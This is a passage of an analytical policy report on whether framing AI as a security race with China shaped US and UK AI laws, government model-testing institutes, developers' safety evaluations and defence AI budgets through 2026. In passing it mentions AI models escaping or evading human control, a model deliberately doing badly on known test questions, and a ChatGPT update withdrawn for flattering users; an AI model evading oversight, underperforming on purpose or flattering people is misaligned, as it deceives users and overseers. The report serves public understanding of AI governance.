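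Supporters of the ban kept making this argument after the vote. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that America was in a global race and should not "shackle" its companies with conflicting state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on overriding state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law to replace them, though the draft was to leave child-safety laws in place. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order did less than the Senate's ban would have. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) treats it as background to a later order on security.

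### Federal policy before and after January 2025

Under President Biden, federal documents on AI discussed harms to ordinary people at length. The clearest evidence is in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), which compares the vocabulary of official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China, supposedly dating from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang linked terms that tended to appear within 15 words of each other, then measured each term's influence in the resulting network. Their measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for a term with strong links to other high-scoring terms.

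In the American network, the top five were education (0.437), employment (0.401), finance (0.401), justice (0.385) and health (0.357). Guo and Zhang conclude that the United States governs AI sector by sector, treating it as a set of risks to manage in schools, workplaces and banks. This appears to contradict the complaint that security has pushed such concerns out of official policy.

The scores are less impressive than they look because these words are rare. "Finance" occurs six times in the American texts and "education" and "employment" 16 times each, compared with 152 for "risk". The published figures imply a network of 50 terms in which "education" links directly to only eight others, while "risk" links to 19 but has an influence score of just 0.0145.

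The method helps to explain this. Guo and Zhang measured the strength of a link between two terms, *x* and *y*, with the formula

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] / −log₂P(*x*, *y*)

where P is the share of 15-word windows that contain the term or the pair. If two words only ever appear together, all three probabilities equal the same number, *p*. The formula then reduces to −log₂*p* divided by −log₂*p*, which is 1, the highest possible value, however rare the words are. A few sentences listing "education, employment, finance, health and justice" could therefore create a tight cluster of strong links and push all five words to the top.

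The texts also seem to come mostly from one administration. Guo and Zhang name only one American document, Biden's executive order of October 2023. The most frequent term in the American texts is "automated system", with 209 uses. That was the central phrase of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden's White House published in October 2022, so the collection may include a document from before the stated period. "Discrimination" and "surveillance" are also common, but China, competition and dominance are missing from the published list of terms. The study therefore describes Biden-era language and cannot show whether race framing later displaced it.

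The AI Action Plan of July 2025 used very different language, opening with the race for global dominance. According to Transformer's summary, it called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. Three weeks after the Senate rejected the ban, the plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal AI funding. It also recommended reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

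That recommendation is one of the clearest signs of crowding out in federal policy, because a plan about beating other countries gave a consumer regulator a reason to pursue fewer cases. The plan also discussed some domestic matters, including retraining workers and stopping people from using deepfakes as false evidence in court.

It is harder to tell whether race framing caused the change. The companies whose proposals mentioned China sent them to the White House in March 2025, but Trump had already made dominance and fewer burdens the plan's purpose in January. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas", without citing China. A party that dislikes regulation would probably have weakened these rules anyway. Race framing may have affected how far the party went and how many people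 it persuaded, but the documents don't show how much of the change came from race framing and how much from the party's dislike of regulation.

### The order that Trump postponed

The best evidence that race framing can change a federal decision comes from May 2026, when it delayed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the order after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld because of its hacking abilities. The order would have set up a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they were in favour.

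Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI hours before a ceremony planned for 21 May, to which the White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

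People familiar with the decision gave other accounts. Sources told the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, persuaded the White House to stop. They found support among officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. Some of the sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) attributed the postponement to several chief executives being unable to attend.

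Trump's remark is still unusually good evidence. He was the person deciding, he gave the reason in public on the same day, and he was halting something his own officials had prepared. The lobbying is consistent with his explanation, since Musk and the others could have succeeded by appealing to his concern about the lead. But it does mean he may have repeated their argument mainly because he wanted to please them. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), stresses that the companies had little to fear from the order, which disclaimed any mandatory authority.

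The delay lasted 12 days. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the text was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May, according to the legal publication Lawfare. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90, and the secretary of commerce would join the consultations. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days. The concern about China therefore shortened the government's voluntary access by at most 60 days.

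*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, combines both strands of security framing. It credits America's lead to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and speaks of "global AI dominance", though it never names China. It also sets up defences against AI-assisted hacking, and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. The classified tests it requires measure only a model's cyberattack capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it.

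Some ordinary people stand to gain from the order. It calls for better tools against hackers for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, under laws that include those on identity fraud and wire fraud. But that instruction would not cover a scammer who cloned a voice without hacking anything, or an employer with a biased hiring program.

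Leaders in Washington kept citing the race with China when reporters asked about regulation. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead the charge on AI safety rules and that losing the American edge over China would be a "national security threat". Chen (2026) reported this, citing Axios, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Johnson also accepted a need for "guardrails". His remark is consistent with Congress's failure to act on AI safety, but it doesn't show that security framing caused that failure, since Congress also fails to act on many subjects unrelated to China.

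Congress has also acted on at least one domestic harm despite race framing. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz, who championed the ban on state AI laws a few weeks later, was one of its sponsors. The law places duties on the people who post the images and the sites that host them, but almost none on the companies that train AI models, so a legislator could support it without thinking that it would slow America down in the AI race.

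### State laws on catastrophe, and on chatbots

Three large states passed laws on frontier models despite warnings about China. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

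These laws reflect catastrophic-misuse framing, but not only that framing. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Loss of control falls outside both strands of security framing. The definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as a chatbot harming a thousand teenagers one at a time.

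The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. This looks like the process critics describe, in which one narrow definition of AI risk spreads from law to law.

But the same states also passed laws on everyday harms, as the table shows.

| Law | Signed | Harm | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophes | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks; requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
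| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Catastrophes | Similar, with reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar to the two above | Adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content involving companion chatbots | Requires safety procedures and special protections for children; lets injured users sue |
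| Illinois HB 3773 | August 2024 | Discrimination at work | Bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate |

Newsom signed SB 243, the law on chatbots, two weeks after SB 53. SB 243 is stronger in one respect, because people injured by a chatbot can sue, while only the attorney general can enforce developers' safety duties under SB 53. Illinois addressed discrimination nearly two years before it addressed frontier models. There is no sign that attention to catastrophic risks kept chatbots off the agenda in California or discrimination off the agenda in Illinois.

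Bills on everyday harms did fail in California. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have set much stricter limits on chatbots for children, and SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He said both were too broad. But the legislature had found time to pass them, so SB 53 had not crowded them out. Crowding out through lack of time is more plausible in Congress, since state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year.

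SB 53 also casts doubt on the reasons Newsom gave in 2024. He criticized SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models and ignoring how people used them, but the law he signed does the same. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of developers. It has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement, and relies mostly on publication and reporting. It kept the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had said she supported, whistleblower protections and a public computing project called CalCompute. The burden on the industry seems to have mattered more to Newsom than the kind of risk the bill addressed.

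Given these laws, race framing probably cannot stop states from regulating AI, but it may have weakened the laws they passed. Legislators can avoid a veto by requiring less, and a campaign against one bill can influence how they draft the next. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 was due to the warnings about China rather than the many other objections.

### The 2026 elections

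The November 2026 midterms followed a year of publicity about cyberattacks, runaway systems and China. Candidates of both parties campaigned on more familiar issues, including job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The message tests would suggest this result, since warnings about jobs and children did better in them than warnings about weapons.

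Race framing was well funded in the campaign. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. Transformer reported that the fund promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". After the vote, another Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring AI safety had done well.

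The results do not prove that voters rejected the argument about China. The same article found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in an election about many other things, so a group that backed Republicans would have looked unsuccessful whatever its advertisements said.

The elections may matter more for who controls the agenda. From January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Surveillance, privacy and state laws should get more time, because Democrats emphasized them at the June 2026 cybersecurity hearing. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But any bill will still need either enough votes in both houses to override a veto or the signature of Trump,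 who postponed even a voluntary order because of the race with China.

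## Does security framing change what AI systems are tested for?

Governments can change what a testing office looks for without passing a law. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and in 2025 each removed "safety" from its institute's name. The institutes examine powerful models, often before release, and advise companies and officials, but neither is a regulator. If they stop looking for a harm, a model may reach the public before any government has tested it for that harm.

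### Britain drops bias and adds fraud

The British institute began with a wide remit. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would explore risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a founding paper from the government, set four priorities for early tests: abilities that could help criminals and attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation and discrimination. In February 2024, effects on society were still one of the institute's four areas for pre-release testing, according to the trade association techUK (2024).

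On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Independent reported that he insisted its work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

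That misdescribes the founding remit, but it is closer to the truth about the institute's published tests. In November 2024 the British and American institutes released a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and tried to break its safeguards, but did not report a test for bias. The new name may therefore have confirmed a choice the institute's staff had largely made already. Kyle did not break down how they had spent their time, so outsiders cannot tell how much work on bias they were doing before the name changed.

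Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the government had previously committed to tackling these risks through its own AI institute. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". Birtwistle cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the best-known Dutch scandal, a tax authority's system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly singled out thousands of families. Whatever its name, an institute that tests general-purpose models before release would probably never have examined that system.

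The UK's AI Security Institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed this as a sign that it might study the dangers of military AI. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would be used to approve military systems before they were ready.

Kyle also announced that the institute would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office and study crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Both are forms of misuse that fall short of an existential risk, which critics say security framing pushes aside. Both crimes have a culprit, so they count as security under the Center for AI Policy's distinction between safety and security.

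Some of the institute's research on society also continued. In July 2025 its researchers, with colleagues at several universities, released *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of how well 19 models changed the political views of nearly 77,000 people. In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* included a survey in which about a third of British participants said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Kyle mentioned neither subject in his statement to Parliament, so the statement is an incomplete guide to what the institute studies.

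### The American institute and its three names

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave the centre a remit devoted largely to national security.

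The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This remit combined both strands of security framing, and the race now influenced whose models the centre examined as well as what it tested them for. But FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described the centre's main role as "more or less the same" as before. The joint test of Claude in 2024 supports that judgement.

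Testing still covered one social harm, misinformation, when it might serve a foreign government. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party more often than American models did.

In spring 2026 the government expanded its testing. Concern about Mythos, the Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, led officials to reconsider safety measures "once shrugged off", according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). They discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this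 a sharp change from an approach that prioritized fast innovation to beat China.

The administration was still talking about beating China when a demonstration of hacking ability seems to have made testing more attractive to its officials. This is evidence against the idea that framing AI as a race always weakens oversight. It is stronger evidence that security framing steers oversight toward security risks, since the episode led to more testing for hacking and no known testing for discrimination.

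In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the officials in charge of security had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity. CAISI was to continue testing models internally. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

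The pause had at least one exception. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, covered a new Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI found that the model matched the hacking abilities of an American model released about four months earlier. Its safeguards let it help develop ways of attacking software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The published summary mentions neither bias nor effects on children. This single report is consistent with a policy of publicizing Chinese models' weaknesses and keeping American models' weaknesses private, but it doesn't establish that such a policy existed.

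On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI was renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Apart from the new term, its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the remit of June 2025, so a dramatic name can mean very little for the tests.

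The restrictions on publishing and the loss of leaders may matter more. The centre had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought a closer connection to the president could give the centre more influence. In June, the House Science Committee had advanced a bill to put the centre into law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre.

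### The secret tests for hacking

Trump's June order requires classified hacking tests and gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the decisive role in them, rather than the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government, and later a few trusted partners, early access to such a model. The Federal Register text gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary.

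The government had already shown that it would not rely only on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, said in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), that the bureau had never used its power over exports to control access to a model in this way. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

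*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests in the new White House framework as assessments of what models could do in an attack. A White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Even allied governments did not know whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

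Chris McGuire, the analyst who stresses America's advantage in chips, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. His objection is notable because he does not oppose treating AI as a security matter. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

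The government has a good reason to keep part of the framework secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government feared most. But Protect Democracy argued that the order classifies only the testing method, not the terms on which companies hand over models or the rules for choosing trusted partners. It sued in September after four records requests produced nothing. The government soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) said the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

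The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise in October. Federally funded research centres that already handle secret defence work would check the NSA's tests, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners. This would let outsiders catch technical errors while the test questions stayed secret, but it would not widen the tests beyond hacking.

The table compares the harms that each government named when it set out what its testers would examine.

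| Harm | British institute, 2023 | British institute, February 2025 | CAISSI, November 2026 | Classified U.S. tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Models acting outside human control | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |
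| Persuasion and disinformation | Named | Not named | Foreign influence only | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Ruled out as a focus | Not named | Not named |
| Psychological harm | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The last column covers few risks, even among catastrophic ones. An order written after a hacking scare produced a test for hacking, while biological weapons remained the responsibility of a weakened civilian centre. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article reposted by the AI Now Institute, says the leaked parts of the framework seem to leave out many core AI safety concerns. Attention to one security risk can apparently crowd out attention to another. But because the framework is secret, few people outside the government and the companies can check whether officials have since broadened it.

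### What developers test before release

AI developers usually publish two kinds of document about their tests. A safety framework names the dangers that would make the company add safeguards or hold a model back. A system card, or model card, reports the company's test results for a particular model. System cards cover everyday harms more than frameworks do, so the frameworks alone would suggest that developers pay almost no attention to such harms.

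The frameworks in force in late 2025 were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The table compares them with each company's report on one of its main models that year: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4. Companies revise both kinds of document often, so the table covers only 2025.

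| Company | Dangers in the safety framework | Everyday harms in the model report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research; hacking under observation, with no formal threshold | Bias, child safety |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Bias; mental health and emotional reliance, in an October addendum |
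| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that evade control | Child safety |
| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Child safety |

All four frameworks include weapons, but none includes discrimination or harm to children. OpenAI's criteria help explain why. A danger had to be able to cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm had to be sudden or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that gave slightly worse career advice to women would not meet these criteria, even if many millions of women used it, because each case would be small and the harm would build up gradually.

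AI developers have both removed persuasion from their risk frameworks and added it. OpenAI made it one of four main categories in its first framework, published in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models and users. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Two months earlier, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had listed manipulation among the risks that developers should assess, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. Google had signed the code, which may have influenced its decision, though it could also have acted on its own research.

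Companies test some harms much more thoroughly than others. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon by giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the danger threshold in the company's framework, and released it with stronger safeguards.

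Anthropic and OpenAI both tested for bias with BBQ, a public set of multiple-choice questions. A typical question describes two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which of them struggled with a phone. If the text does not give enough information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that passes might still rank job applicants unfairly. An equivalent of the weapons trial would compare whom recruiters chose from hundreds of applications with and without the model.

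Tests for everyday harms can also affect a release. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had met the child-safety thresholds it required for launch. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and afterwards said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. For weapons and hacking, though, companies publish safety frameworks that set out in advance what they will do about the dangers.

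OpenAI expanded its mental health testing after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025 over his death. Its standard tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Years of talk about weapons and China did not prevent this change, although they may have delayed it.

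*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It covers 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations published after release. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously.

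Critics of security framing would expect that decline, but the study was not designed to find its cause. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. This suggests commercial motives, which would exist without any talk of national security. The study also measured what companies reported, so a company could have tested for bias as much as before and published less about it.

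Outsiders cannot fill every gap. University researchers can question a finished model about race or religion, but only the developer knows what data it used and what it paid the people who filtered that data. Independent researchers also usually start their tests after release, when a harmful model may already have millions of users.

### Other reasons for the pattern

Governments have a practical reason to test first for weapons and hacking. The British institute's founding paper argued that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the work "require[s] access to very sensitive knowledge". A university has no safe way to check whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents is accurate, but it can easily test for stereotypes. It makes sense for a government with few experts to assign them to tests that nobody else can do.

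The need for secrecy explains the British government's early choices better than its later exclusion of bias, since secrecy in one test does not prevent staff from running another. It also explains the NSA's role better than CAISI's. CAISI is supposed to lead unclassified tests for hacking and biological and chemical weapons, so at least part of that work does not depend on secret knowledge.

In the United States, the change of government is the strongest alternative explanation to security framing. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks. That recommendation reflected a political objection to the subjects themselves. An administration with those views would probably have kept discrimination out of government tests even without security concerns about weapons or China.

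The same explanation works less well for Britain. Labour had been in office for seven months when Kyle renamed the institute, and he defended his department's other work on bias. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, though no published document shows this. They acted in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI in Paris, and Kyle's mention of free speech echoed American complaints about censorship. Britain is the better example for critics because its government accepted the importance of bias but removed it from the institute's scope while giving the institute a security label. However, the tests published in 2024 suggest that the loss was small.

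Other regulators also have a good claim to deal with discrimination. Whether a hiring program is unfair depends not only on the underlying model but also on the employer's instructions, the applicants and what managers do with the scores. Under the British founding paper, evaluators were expected to study some social effects after release, using records of how people used AI and reports of what had gone wrong. An employment regulator is well placed to gather that evidence from employers.

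OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let government testers examine models before public release, but no comparable arrangement gives equality or employment regulators the same access. If a new model marked down older applicants, a regulator would probably learn of it from complaints, after many employers had built the model into their hiring programs.

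## Does security framing change what is funded?

Governments fund AI work mostly through defence and civilian research budgets, and foundations also give grants. Growth in one of these sources does not necessarily mean a cut in another. The US Congress sets the budgets of the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, in separate bills. A law also set separate limits for defence and other programmes for 2024 and 2025, so money for military AI in those years could not come out of civilian research.

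### What the Pentagon asked for

Transformer reported that the Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Budget documents confirm both figures. The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Budget Request* (2020) listed $0.8 billion for AI in a presentation about "great power competition", and a separate department summary listed $841 million. The department's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2023) listed $1.8 billion.

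AI remained a small item, growing from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of the department's budget for research, development and testing. Some of the growth may come from a change in what officials counted, since the 2024 figure included workforce development and data management across the department. When DefenseScoop (2024) asked what the next year's $1.8 billion covered, officials could not immediately list all the programmes.

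| Fiscal year | Request | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $841 million | AI, with $1.7 billion for autonomy listed separately |
| 2022 | $874 million | AI |
| 2023 | No figure | |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI, including workforce and data management |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI, with no full list of programmes |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy together, mostly drones |
| 2027 | $48.9 billion | AI, mostly computing infrastructure, with $53.6 billion for drones listed separately |

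The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the Fox News article *Pentagon’s $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in ‘race to achieve superiority’* (Elkind, 2023), in which one expert called AI "the arms race of our generation".

The last two rows do not continue the earlier series. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), nearly nine-tenths of the 2026 total was for uncrewed aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles. The 2027 figure is the sum of three items in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). The largest is $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning regional computing centres, portable computing units for troops and some facilities that contractors would own and run. Another $2.4 billion is for classified projects, and $500 million is for uses such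 as intelligence reports and maintenance. MeriTalk gives a higher total of $58.5 billion because it includes joint command-and-control systems.

It is hard to say how much race framing contributed to the growth up to 2024. The Pentagon called China its "pacing challenge", but it used that description to justify its whole $842 billion budget, including fighter jets and missiles, so the description can't explain why AI funding grew faster than other items. Improvements in AI itself are an obvious alternative explanation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also wanted much more funding. A fivefold rise from the 2021 request would have been about $4.2 billion, more than twice the Pentagon's 2025 request.

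Security framing more plausibly influenced the 2027 request. Sovereign AI infrastructure had received no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request...*, and the department justified the request as a way to "build enduring strategic advantage".

But Congress seems unlikely to provide the money. The department put all $48.9 billion in a one-time $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple Senate majority. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported on 19 November that many Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt. Four days later, *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time".

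The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Defense, 2027*, would save nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into the regular budget. New munitions contracts, missile defence and F-35 jets seem to account for about $56 billion of that, which would leave at most $13 billion for everything else, less than a third of what the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure alone. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee cited threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and complained that American stocks of munitions were too small. It accepted the security argument for a record defence budget, but gave missiles priority over data centres.

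AI software has had the same difficulty. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) points out that President Trump ordered the security agencies in June to adopt AI faster, then sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion with no dedicated money for the software. Commanders mostly pay for it from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, which sells military planning software, would gain from a dedicated fund. His account still shows how one security need can crowd out another.

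### Contracts with AI companies

The companies that promoted the race earliest have won large contracts. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The four agreements could total $800 million, almost as much as the Pentagon's whole AI budget request for 2021.

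These amounts are mostly ceilings, and the Pentagon can spend much less. They are also small relative to the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in June 2025, so the full $200 million would have been 2 per cent of that. Direct military income was therefore a weaker reason for OpenAI to talk about China than its interest in avoiding state laws and using copyrighted text. A programme the size of sovereign AI infrastructure would give computing companies a much stronger reason.

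None of this shows that the Pentagon chose a supplier because of what its executives said about China. To test that, researchers would need the losing companies' bids and the officials' reasons for rejecting them, and the government rarely publishes either in full.

### Testing and civilian research

Security framing has not brought the American testing institute much money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when the Pentagon was requesting $1.8 billion for AI. The institute may have had more resources than this suggests, since it can borrow staff from the larger agency it belongs to.

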